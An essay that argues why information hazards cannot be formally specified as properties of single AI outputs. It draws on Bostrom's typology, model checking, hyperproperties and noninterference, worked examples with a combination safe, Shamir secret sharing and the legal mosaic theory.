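# Why information hazards resist formal specification as properties of outputs

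## Information hazards and formal specifications

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The idea comes from philosophy, but it is useful in designing AI systems that answer questions, because their builders want them to be helpful without revealing anything hazardous. For some other kinds of software, engineers can write down what the software must never do and then use a second program to prove that it never does it. Whether anyone can write "reveal nothing hazardous" as a rule that a machine could check depends largely on whether the rule has to mention only the text the system produces or also what happens after someone reads it.

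### What counts as an information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people. It defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information, partly because the ways it causes harm are often obvious. He also left out speech that causes harm as a command, so a dictator's order to invade is not an information hazard in his sense, even though it causes great harm.

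Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed, and three of his categories matter most for a system that produces text. His examples of these mostly involve weapons, but milder ones work just as well. A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the time a family will be back, which would help a burglar (Bostrom also uses the burglar, in another context). An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a person with the right skills even without specific facts. Simply showing that something is possible can also be enough. When a magician performs a new trick, rivals in the audience learn that it can be done, and a good one may work out the method alone.

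An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public. Every map of a town shows the quiet street parallel to the main road, but the people who live there aren't harmed until a traffic bulletin recommends it as a route. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do damage has far too many options to search through, so anyone who points out the promising ones saves him the search. Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it, since people who notice may conclude that the idea is worth having.

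The definition leaves much to settle before it can become a rule. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer of Bostrom's paper, stresses that a hazard is a risk of harm, not a certainty. A paper about a technology that might be dangerous can create an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Its author adds, in a reply to readers, that the harm need not outweigh the good, so some hazardous information is still worth spreading. Bostrom concludes that such hazards are everywhere and that people often do best to ignore them. A rule against every hazardous disclosure would therefore forbid a large share of useful answers. A usable rule needs a threshold, and applying it requires someone to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

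Anyone writing a formal specification must also decide whose harm counts. When the police find out where a criminal is hiding, the criminal is harmed, but Bostrom does not want to call that a risk, because the harm is justified. He grants that it is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

### What a specification is

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. To write one, an engineer first chooses what to record about the system at each moment. The record of one moment is called a state, and the sequence of states from start-up onwards is called a run. A system has many possible runs, depending on what people do to it. In the simplest case, a specification sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the system meets the specification if all its possible runs are acceptable.

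Take a lift that must never move with its doors open. Two facts matter at each moment, whether the doors are open and whether the cabin is moving. That gives four possible states, and the rule forbids exactly one of them. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for words like "next", "until" and "always". In that notation the lift rule is

G ¬(open ∧ moving)

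where G (for "globally") means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Suppose the lift starts with its doors closed and the cabin still. It can then open the doors or start moving. With the doors open, it can only close them, and while the cabin is moving, it can only stop. A checking program follows each of these steps from the starting state and finds that the lift can reach three of the four states but never the forbidden one. This amounts to a proof covering every journey the lift could make, including those nobody thought to test. If an engineer had let the doors start opening slightly before the cabin stops, to save a second, the program would have found a path to the forbidden state and printed it: closed and still, then closed and moving, then open and moving. Computer scientists call this procedure model checking.

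The checking program is one kind of verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that argues for mathematical guarantees about AI systems, places verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Informal testing is near the bottom, and tools that search automatically for inputs on which the system fails are in the middle. At level 8, the tool can state, after a finite amount of work, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure. In a proof like the one for the lift, that limit is zero. At level 10, people can also read the proof and check it themselves. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above. Testers who attack a model for months and find nothing have shown much less, because the failure they were looking for may still be there.

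Any such proof assumes a description of the system. The proof about the lift, for instance, assumes that the door sensor works. But the description can be very small, because the rule refers only to the lift itself. It can leave out the passengers' reasons for travelling, since these don't affect whether the doors are open.

### Outputs and outcomes

For a system that answers questions, an output rule accepts or rejects an answer based on its text alone. A slightly richer rule also takes the input into account. For example, a developer can require that code translated into another programming language behave the same way as the original. An outcome rule concerns what happens in the world after the output arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, meaning a mathematical description of what the system's outputs lead to, a verifier can only check relations between inputs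 and outputs, while people often want a guarantee about the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Bostrom tells a family story that shows how a remark can satisfy a rule about outputs and still cause the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. When his father had to miss an important football match, he would plan to watch the repeat and avoid any news that might give him the result. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the match live, could not help alluding to it, and the father guessed from the allusions who had won. An output rule forbidding the grandfather to mention the score or the winner is easy to write, and a program could instantly check a transcript against it. The grandfather might well have passed. But the father wanted to watch the repeat without knowing the result, and to check for that outcome, a verifier would need some account of what he was likely to infer from a given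 remark. It would also need the result of the match, since "the home side won" spoils the game only if the home side did win. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and a reader cannot in general tell from a sentence alone whether it is true.

Some rules can be specified without describing the world outside the system. Among the tasks that need no elaborate specification, Dalrymple and colleagues list a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. The rule doesn't cover what users do after they log in. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust version of the rule would require a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the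 model's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings. "Harm" is also vague, with borderline cases on which reasonable people disagree.

A developer might settle for a proxy, something that is easier to define and measure than harm and usually accompanies it. A list of forbidden phrases would be a crude example. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal circumstances but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The better the system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

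Developers still have good reasons to want output rules to suffice. A checker can examine the complete text and block it before anyone reads it. If the rule is fixed, the same text gets the same verdict every time, and an outside auditor can repeat the check. Most importantly, a developer who could prove safety from the text alone would not need a model to predict what people will do with what they read. Even Dalrymple and colleagues, who are optimistic about formal guarantees, doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection.

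### Rules that engineers already specify and enforce

Formal rules for language models do exist, mostly for models that act. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools or directing a robot. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions. A plan satisfies a rule if the record of actions and states that it produces makes a formula true, much as with the lift. One of their examples is

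G(¬authenticated ⇒ ¬access)

which forbids the agent to touch the data at any moment when it has not been through authentication. Another requires the agent to verify the result of a tool call at the very next step.

Dantas and colleagues compare seven verification and enforcement systems by subject. These systems best cover rules about the order of actions and the use of tools, and five have explicitly evaluated rules on order. Whether an account number supplied by the agent is genuine gets much less attention, and none of the seven fully deals with it. A system called Agent-C enforces rules by steering the language model while it generates a tool call, so that it produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. On customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, this raised the share of cases in which GPT-5 kept to the rules from 83.7% to 100%. The reviewers rate the certainty of the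 evidence for such perfect scores as "Very Low", their lowest grade, and they give the same grade to seven of the nine main claims they examined. They also left out work on chatbots that only talk, so the review does not show how well text filters perform.

Translating English into a formula is a separate problem. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions of planning problems that were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model captured it 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may well do better, but the kind of error matters more here than the rate. If the formula is wrong, a checker can run correctly and report no violation, and the developer then has a proof of a different property from the one intended.

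There is a further step in model checking that the lift makes easy to overlook. Before the checker starts, somebody has to attach labels to the states. Dantas and colleagues give "authenticated" as an example, and also a label for the exposure of personal information. The checker takes these labels as given. A login module can supply "authenticated", because logging in is an event inside the software. If some module could supply the label "hazardous" just as dependably, the formal rule would be as short as the one for the lift:

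G ¬hazardous

Temporal logic does not help build a module that labels answers "hazardous". It specifies how labels relate to one another over time, but not how to determine whether a label applies. To decide whether an answer is hazardous, the module would have to apply Bostrom's definition, which, unlike the conditions a login module checks, refers to harm and the people who might cause it.

Suppose a safe has a three-digit code, and a system truthfully tells a visitor, "the last digit is 7". A program that reads the whole answer cannot determine from it what the visitor already knew about the code or what he intends to do with the safe.

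## How the same text can be harmless to one recipient and dangerous to another

Besides the visitor's knowledge and intentions, the harm depends on what he is able to do and on how things stand with the safe, since the owner may have changed the code this morning. Write o for the output, k for the recipient's prior knowledge, c for his capabilities, i for his intentions and w for the state of the world. The harm is then a function of all five:

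H(o, k, c, i, w)

The hazard of an output o for a given recipient is the expected harm if he receives it minus the expected harm if he receives nothing. Nobody can calculate this difference for most outputs, but defining it is still useful because it shows how much a rule based on o alone leaves out.

Suppose a developer wants to allow an output when H is at or below some threshold and block it otherwise. If two users fall on opposite sides of the threshold for the same output, a rule based only on the output will be wrong about one of them. If all users fall on the same side, the developer can write the correct verdict into the rule. An output rule can therefore be exact, never blocking a harmless disclosure or allowing a harmful one, only if each output puts all the recipients in the deployment on the same side. A rule could be exact for a system that only a bank's own locksmiths use, and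 stop being exact when the bank opens the system to the public. Checking the question along with the answer doesn't solve the problem, since a locksmith and a burglar can type the same question.

Well-meaning people can still harm themselves or others with what they learn. In one of Bostrom's examples, a job applicant who knows more than his rival harms the rival by getting the job, without wishing him ill. In another, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands. He learns that it commands him to drink sea water. The information is true, since the scripture does contain the command, and Bob means no harm to anyone, but it hurts him because of what he already believed.

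### One guess at the safe

The safe is simple enough to put numbers into the function. Assume that all 1,000 codes are equally likely at the start and that the lock allows a single guess. Then

H = v × a × m × (p₁ − p₀)

where v is the value of the contents, a is 1 if the recipient can get to the safe and 0 if he can't, and m is the probability that he will try to rob it. His chances of guessing the code are p₀ before he hears that the last digit is 7, and p₁ afterwards. The table assumes that the safe holds £10,000 and that everyone except the owner would rob it if he could.

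| Recipient | Chance of guessing before | Chance after | Information gained | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar who knows nothing about the code | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.3 bits | £90 |
| Burglar who knows the first two digits | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 bits | £9,000 |
| The owner | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | £0 |
| Would-be thief who cannot reach the safe | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.3 bits | £0 |

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The ignorant burglar goes from 1,000 possible codes to 100, and the informed burglar goes from ten possible codes to one. Both have cut their list by a factor of ten, which is about 3.3 bits. But the ignorant burglar's chance of success has risen by 0.009 and the informed burglar's by 0.9, a hundred times as much. The thief who can't reach the safe has learned the same amount but can't use it. A limit on the number of bits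 a system may reveal would treat all three cases alike.

The output can also be more dangerous in the hands of the ignorant burglar. If the lock allows ten guesses instead of one, the informed burglar could already open it by trying every possible last digit, so the output saves him a few minutes but doesn't improve his chances. It raises the ignorant burglar's chance from 0.01 to 0.1. Changing the number of guesses therefore reverses which burglar the output helps more, even though the text and what each man already knows stay the same.

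Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much information a system leaks, already describe recipients in roughly these terms. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) give their attacker prior knowledge, which he updates by Bayes' rule, and a "gain function" that represents his goals and capabilities. One of their measures, also used in the table above, is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, which equals the probability of his most likely candidate. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) illustrates how different the gain functions for a single output can be. One adversary only wants to know whether Alice's data are in a database, while another is rewarded for every person he places correctly.

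Measuring a leak in bits can be even more misleading than it was with the safe. In an example that Soares and colleagues take from earlier work, a program's secret is 00, 10 or 11, and the attacker gives 00 a probability of 7/8 and the others 1/16 each. The program then produces an output that rules out 00. The attacker now knows the first digit, but his uncertainty has risen from about 0.67 bits to 1, because he was nearly sure before and now faces an even choice. Subtracting gives a leak of minus a third of a bit. Soares and colleagues fix this by separating what the attacker believes from the probabilities used to score his guess. Before the output he would have guessed 00 and been wrong, so his real chance of guessing the secret has risen from 0 to 1/2.

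A burglar might be certain that a safe's three-digit code begins with 42 when it actually begins with 31. On hearing the last digit, he thinks his chance of opening the safe has risen from 0.1 to 1, but it is still zero. A verifier with a perfect record of his beliefs would still need the true code to work out that the disclosure is harmless.

### Judging each output by its worst recipient

A developer can try to remove the recipient from the function's inputs. One way is to estimate the most harm anyone could do with each output, and block the output if that harm exceeds the threshold. If the population and the state of the world are fixed, the verdict then depends only on the text.

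"The last digit is 7" fails this test because of the burglar who lacks only that digit. Many other sentences fail it too. Suppose the owner took her code from the number of the bus she rides to work. A burglar who knows this but not which bus she takes needs only a timetable. If she took the code from the end of her phone number, he needs only the phone book. The more people use a system, the more likely it is that one of them lacks only the fact it is about to give out. The developer of a system open to everybody has to assume that such a person exists for nearly every fact.

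The worst-recipient rule would forbid even more text if it also counted harm to the recipients themselves. Bostrom notes that a vivid description of a fine wine could tempt a recovering alcoholic, so the rule would rule out wine reviews. He also describes a cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997, in which an explosion with a strobe effect sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Between 5% and 10% of viewers had mild symptoms, some perhaps from mass hysteria, but most viewers were unharmed. Judging by the worst recipient is absurd for the bus timetable but sensible for the cartoon, because the cartoon did serious harm and the audience would have lost nothing with a duller explosion.

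Information theorists do take the worst case. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) compares the best reward an adversary can expect with the output to the best he can expect without it, and takes the largest ratio over everything he might be trying to guess and every way of rewarding him. For a system that reveals the last digit of the code, this ratio is ten, so no adversary's expected reward can grow more than tenfold, whatever his motives. The worst case was supposed to remove the need to know where the recipient started, but assessing the harm still requires it, because a tenfold increase turns a chance of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 10 into a certainty.

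### Averaging over recipients

The other way to remove the recipient is to take the average. Suppose that everyone who hears the digit is a burglar with access to the safe, and that 1 in 1,000 of them knows the first two digits. The mean increase in the chance of success is

0.999 × 0.009 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0099

If the informed burglars are 1 in 10 instead, it is

0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.098

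With a threshold of 0.05, the rule allows the sentence in the first town and forbids it in the second. The verdict changes when about 1 burglar in 22 is informed. The text is the same in both towns, so the rule depends on each town's population as well as on the output, and applying it requires up-to-date information about that population.

The average can also fall without any burglar becoming less dangerous. If the service in the second town, where the sentence fails, is also offered to nine times as many people who live abroad and can't get near the safe, the mean falls to about 0.0098 and the sentence passes. Adding up the harm instead of averaging it fixes this problem, but the total still depends on how many informed burglars there are.

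In practice a developer would have trouble finding out even what share of the people who get the last digit of a code are burglars who already have the first two. These burglars have more reason to ask than other people in the town, so a census of the population would understate that share. The share may also grow as people learn that the system answers such questions.

If recipients differed only a little, the worst-case harm from a text would be close to the average harm, and either would be a reasonable estimate for any one recipient. How much the distinction matters therefore depends on how much real recipients differ when they get the same information.

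### Skills that documents do not carry

Bostrom's idea hazards require a "suitably prepared developer". He remarks that even the idea of a nuclear bomb is a hazard only in combination with other beliefs, such as those about physics and technology. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a relevant American experiment. The Livermore laboratory in California chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded. Three people with no training in physics would presumably have failed with the same information.

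Historians of science have found, however, that turning a design on paper into a weapon takes a good deal of skill, which they call tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as knowledge that people carry in themselves rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which children don't learn from a list of instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, even if every textbook survived.

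As part of their evidence, Mackenzie and Spinardi cite two countries that tried to copy the first American device from the same design information. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the project, including Fuchs. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The British copy also took longer and came out rather different. Lack of skill may not have been the only obstacle, because the Soviet Union was also building a whole industry in a country wrecked by the war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.

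A comparison within the United States avoids that problem. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis recounts how the government founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, at Los Alamos, but had never built a weapon. Their first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. This comparison is still imperfect, because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying something new and not just following the documents.

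The pattern extends beyond nuclear physics to biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, reports that Soviet production plants received extensive written protocols for two biological weapons but could not make the weapons until the protocols' authors came to help. One plant took five years, much of it spent adapting the instructions to local conditions. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* she adds that success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its work, and that secrecy makes it harder for members of a covert group to learn from each other. If so, the c in the harm function has to describe a whole organisation, and a developer cannot determine it from any single member's skills.

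Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the same limits apply to instructions that an AI system writes, since a novice can't tell whether they contain a serious mistake. The history is a weaker guide here because the plants received documents, whereas a user can ask an AI system what went wrong and try again. Giving that kind of help was part of the visiting scientists' role. She answers that some skills are unconscious, so people pass them on only by working side by side. That is plausible for some skills, but controlled trials with novices are a more direct way than Cold War history to find out how much protection it provides.

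A recipient's skill can also make a trivial remark valuable. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes engineers in a national nuclear programme who had the materials and plenty of information but kept losing machines without knowing why. The cause was a small oversight in the workshop, which they found by trial and error after losing, by Carrigan's estimate, weeks of work. An outsider could have told them the cause in one sentence. That sentence would have been useless to almost everybody else, and few people reading it out of context would have guessed that it concerned weapons.

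### Security advisories

Recipients with similar skills can use the same text for opposite purposes. A security advisory, for example, describes a flaw in a piece of software so that the people who run it can protect themselves. An administrator can use the advisory to fix or shield the program, but an equally skilled attacker can learn from it where to look for the flaw.

The Register (2012) described these two effects in an article on a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec Research Labs, who used data from customers of the company's antivirus software. They identified 18 cases between 2008 and 2011 in which attackers had used a flaw before anyone disclosed it. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times. That figure is an upper extreme and counts attempted attacks, which achieve nothing on machines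 where the administrator has already installed the fix. The 312 days matter as much, because during that time the people who could have fixed the flaw did not know it existed, and a rule that blocked advisories would have let the attacks continue.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* examines a slightly different question, what happens when researchers publish a flaw in full, and finds a smaller effect. Attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, but their total number does not change, which suggests that full disclosure mainly gives defenders less time. This is compatible with Bilge and Dumitras's result, because they compared the periods before and after disclosure, while this study isolates the effect of disclosing fully.

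Its finding about timing bears more directly on the harm function. Full disclosure has a larger effect in periods when many other flaws come to light, perhaps because attackers choose moments when defenders are busy. The same advisory, read by the same people, can therefore do more damage in a busy week than in a quiet one, and only w differs between the two cases.

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing-list announcement, contrasted the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships, and asked how disclosure can both improve and harm security. Part of the answer is that these slogans, like rules about outputs, don't account for who reads the information. Publishing a flaw helps if enough readers can repair it, whereas publishing a ship's sailing date tells its crew nothing new and could help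 an enemy.

### Data that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands

In some cases, one can fairly object that the data are dangerous whoever gets them, and can be withheld without knowing anything about the reader. Bostrom writes of technologies open to abuse "by a wide range of individuals, groups, or states". The example of the safe helps to show when this objection holds.

If the system gives out the whole code, 317, the ignorant burglar's chance of success rises from 0.001 to 1, and the informed burglar's from 0.1 to 1. Their gains, 0.999 and 0.9, are nearly the same because the text now supplies everything that either of them lacked. The function therefore barely depends on prior knowledge. If anyone can also open the lock over the internet, it barely depends on capabilities either.

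That leaves intentions. Most people wouldn't rob the safe, but the developer can't tell who would, so she has to assign every anonymous recipient the same probability of doing so, say 1 in 10,000. If the safe holds £10,000, the expected loss from each disclosure is about £1. If it holds £100 million, the expected loss is about £10,000. Once the contents are valuable enough, the expected loss exceeds any reasonable threshold even though thieves are rare, so the rule refuses every anonymous recipient. Someone who could read minds would still find the rule inexact, because it refuses thousands of honest people for each thief. But it gives the right answer given what the developer knows, and honest people lose little by being refused if they have no use for the code. An owner who has forgotten the code does need it, and an owner who asks has presumably forgotten it.

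So the objection holds for text that supplies nearly everything the task requires, when the means of using it are common, the possible damage is very large and few people have a good reason to want it. A short list of forbidden disclosures is a reasonable rule for such text. The objection does not hold for the last digit alone, the bus timetable or most security advisories.

The history of weapons programmes shrinks the list less than one might expect. Even complete written designs left able people with years of work to do, but Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down without stopping it. Mackenzie and Spinardi warn that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. If the damage would be catastrophic, even a small chance of success may put a recipient who will probably fail over the threshold. For the gravest harms, then,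 a developer can be right to refuse even people who almost certainly lack the skill.

What belongs on the list also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and laboratories now buy the machine and train people to use it. Written instructions that only a few specialists could once follow may similarly become usable by far more people without any change to the text. A change in the world can also make a disclosure safe. Once the owner of the safe resets her lock, the number 317 no longer opens it.

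## Why inspecting single outputs does not show what a system reveals

Suppose a safe's code is 317, and two machines each print a statement about the last digit. One looks up the code and prints "the last digit is 7." The other prints that sentence whatever the code is. The two printouts are identical and true, but only the first machine's printout conveys information about the safe.

The difference would show if a burglar used each machine on many safes with random codes, making one guess at each. He would open 1 safe in 100 with the reading machine, but only 1 in 1,000 with the fixed machine or with no machine. The fixed machine does help him at this particular safe if he trusts it, but only because 7 happens to be right.

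Leakage is therefore a relation between the secret and the output. It depends on what the machine would have printed if the code had been different, which a printout doesn't record. Collecting more printouts while the code stays at 317 doesn't help, because an auditor who gathers a million from each machine will have two identical sets.

### Rules about runs and rules about systems

Clarkson and Schneider make this distinction precise in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They call a run a trace, and a rule that judges runs one at a time, like the one for the lift, a trace property. Formally, a trace property is the set of runs that the rule permits. One of their examples is the rule that a system must not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run in which it does so proves that the system breaks the rule.

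A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. The set of all runs a system can produce describes the system completely, so a hyperproperty specifies which systems are permitted. Suppose a contract requires the mean response time over all runs to be at most one second. A run with a three-second delay is acceptable if the other runs are quick enough, so nobody can judge that run on its own.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, had already defined an influential rule of this kind, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For the safe, the test is whether

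out(w) = out(w without the owner's commands)

for every sequence of commands w, where "out" is what the visitor sees at the end. Say the safe arrives from the factory with the code 000. The owner sets it to 317, the visitor asks for the last digit, and the reading machine prints 7. Now delete the owner's command and run the rest again. The safe is still at 000, so the reading machine prints 0. The two outputs differ, which means that information about what the owner did has reached the visitor. The fixed machine prints 7 both times.

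One such pair of runs can expose a leak but can't rule one out. If the owner had chosen 310, the reading machine would have printed 0 in both runs, and the leak would not have shown. A proof that there is no leak has to cover every sequence of commands.

No rule that looks at one run at a time can do the same job. A set of ten fixed machines, one for each digit, reveals nothing, whichever machine is used, so a correct rule has to permit every run of all ten. Those runs include one with the code 317 and a printout of 7, and another with the code 000 and a printout of 0. Every run of the reading machine matches a run of one of the fixed machines, so the rule has to permit the reading machine too.

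This argument assumes that the record of a run shows only the code and the printout. If the record also shows when a machine reads the safe, an engineer can forbid the machine to print anything afterwards, much like the ban on writing to the network. This rule is a trace property and it stops the leak, but it also stops a machine that has read the safe from printing "good morning". A language model that learned the hazardous fact in training read it before its first conversation, so the rule would forbid it to output anything.

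### Checking two runs at once

When the secret is an ordinary input, verifiers can check noninterference with fairly familiar tools. Clarkson and Schneider describe self-composition, which joins two copies of a program into one. The copies start with the same public inputs and different secrets, and the verifier checks that their public results match at the end. Each run of the combined program represents two runs of the original, so a rule about single runs is enough. However, the combined system is larger. Two copies of the lift have 16 combined states instead of four, and Clarkson and Schneider show that some rules need three copies or more.

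Finkbeiner, in *Temporal Hyperproperties*, surveys a language for writing such rules, HyperLTL, which lets a formula of temporal logic refer to several runs. In that style, a simple version of noninterference for a system that answers questions might be

∀π ∀π′: G(question_π = question_π′) ⇒ G(answer_π = answer_π′)

where π and π′ stand for any two runs. If the questions are the same throughout, the answers must be too, whatever the secrets are. A later survey, Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, covers methods for checking rules like this one, for monitoring them while a system runs, and for constructing systems that obey them.

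A filter that only deletes some of a system's possible runs can never make the system break a trace property, because the property already permitted all the runs that remain, but it can make the system break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and may print 0, print 1 or print the bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the bit is. If an engineer removes the first two options, the system always prints the secret.

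Checking only which outputs are possible is a weak test, however. Suppose the system picks each of its three options a third of the time. Then the printed digit matches the secret bit two times out of three, while a blind guess would match it half the time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random and give almost any sentence some tiny probability, so nearly every model would pass this test. A useful test has to compare how probable each output is under each value of the secret, which in practice takes many runs.

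### Facts that a tester cannot change

All of this works only if the tester can set the code to 317, run the system, set it to 000 and run it again. But much hazardous information is not an input that anyone can set. Suppose the bolt of the safe is made of an alloy that melts at 70 °C, and a chatbot tells a burglar this. To check whether the answer depends on that fact by comparing runs, a tester would need a second run in a world where the alloy melts at a different temperature.

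She can change the system's record of the fact instead. If the chatbot looks up the figure in a database, she edits the entry to 90 °C and asks again. If it learned the figure in training, she would have to train another model on altered documents. McLean makes a similar point from theory in *Security Models and Information Flow*. He found the treatment of causes in such models "very tricky" and concluded that getting it right requires counting the program itself as an input to the system.

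The tester must also decide what else to alter. Suppose the alloy is used in fire sprinklers because it melts so easily. If she changes only the melting point in the training documents, an answer that mentions sprinklers but no temperature is the same in both runs, and the chatbot passes. If she also changes the alloy's uses for consistency, the answer about sprinklers disappears from the second run, and the chatbot fails. In either case, a burglar could learn roughly what he needs from the mention of sprinklers. The verdict on the same chatbot depends on which facts the tester changes, and no fact about the real world determines which choice is right.

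Mathematical facts are a harder case because they are the same in every consistent world. Suppose the safe's owner lives at number 66 and chose the 66th prime number as her code. A burglar who knows this but doesn't know the prime uses a calculator, which correctly returns 317. The calculator has no connection with the safe and would have given the same answer if the owner had changed the code that morning. It therefore passes the noninterference test for the code, even though its answer lets the burglar open the safe.

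Goguen and Meseguer did not claim to cover such cases. They assumed that users could also get information outside the system and did not try to describe it. They also thought someone had to find out what a particular community needed to protect before anyone could write it down as a formal requirement, model the system and verify it. They wrote that only the verification is purely mathematical.

Designers of a system that answers general questions must choose which facts to protect, because every informative answer depends on some fact. A system that satisfied noninterference for all facts would give the same answers in every possible world, as the fixed machine does. Even the lock on the safe fails this test, since it opens for one code and stays shut for the other 999.

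### Digits and shares

Goguen and Meseguer also set aside what they called the aggregation problem, in which users infer something forbidden from several things they are allowed to know. The safe shows why this is a problem for any rule that scores outputs one at a time. Any one digit on its own adds 0.009 to the ignorant burglar's chance of guessing the code, and three times 0.009 is 0.027. But all three digits together add 0.999. In sequence, they add

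0.009 + 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.999

The last digit a burglar learns adds a hundred times as much as the first, whichever digit it is. With a threshold of 0.05, a checker that assumes every request comes from a burglar who knows none of the digits approves all three requests.

Setting the threshold at zero, so that only outputs that don't improve anyone's chances at all are allowed, is still not enough to protect a secret. Shamir (1979) proves this in *How to Share a Secret* with a method that divides a secret (his example is a safe combination) into pieces called shares. Any k shares reveal the secret completely, but any k − 1 reveal nothing.

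For k = 2, the method needs only a straight line. The arithmetic is done on a clock with 1,009 hours, so 1,010 counts as 1. The number of hours has to be a prime larger than the code. Whoever splits the code starts at 317, the code itself, and picks a random step, say 500. The first share is the code plus one step, 817. The second is the code plus two steps, 1,317, which is 308 on this clock. Someone with only the first share can't rule out any code, because exactly one step leads from each possible code to 817, and all steps were equally likely. Someone with both shares can work out that the step from 817 to 308 is 500, then step back once from 817 to reach 317. For k = 3, Shamir uses a quadratic curve instead of a line.

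| Outputs received | Chance of guessing from digits | Chance of guessing from shares (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Real facts rarely divide so cleanly, because nobody designed them to. But as a limiting case, the shares show that no test applied to each output separately, however strict, can limit what several outputs reveal together.

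Clarkson and Schneider use the same example for the rule that a system must never give out all k shares across its runs. If each run gives out one share, an inspector has to see k runs to find a violation. If the rule must hold for every k, no fixed number of runs is enough to catch every violation.

Someone using Shamir's secret sharing scheme can issue new shares for the same secret, and any old shares that have leaked will not combine with the new ones. Real facts, such as the melting point of an alloy, cannot be protected this way.

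### The mosaic argument in secrecy law

Governments faced the same difficulty long before chatbots. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit called intelligence gathering "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. The court has also compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which can help to place other pieces even if it has no obvious importance itself. Lawyers call the argument for secrecy based on this idea the mosaic theory.

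Some official rules cover what pieces of information reveal in combination. Executive Order 13292, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed an additional association or relationship. The association had to meet the usual standards for secrecy and be one that no individual item already revealed.

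*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for people who administer classification rules, argues against classifying mere compilations. It reasons partly that if releasing one unclassified item does zero damage, releasing any number of them also does zero damage, because zeros add up to zero. Shamir's shares are a counterexample, because each share does no damage alone but together they can be used to open the safe.

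The chapter's practical argument is stronger. An adversary who can get all the pieces can compile them himself, so classifying the compilation achieves little. If the whole needs protecting, officials have to withhold at least one piece. They should therefore judge each piece as if the reader were an expert who already knew all the related unclassified information. This also works for shares if officials withhold enough of them to leave fewer than k in circulation. But they can't tell from a share's content whether to withhold it, because that depends on what else is public.

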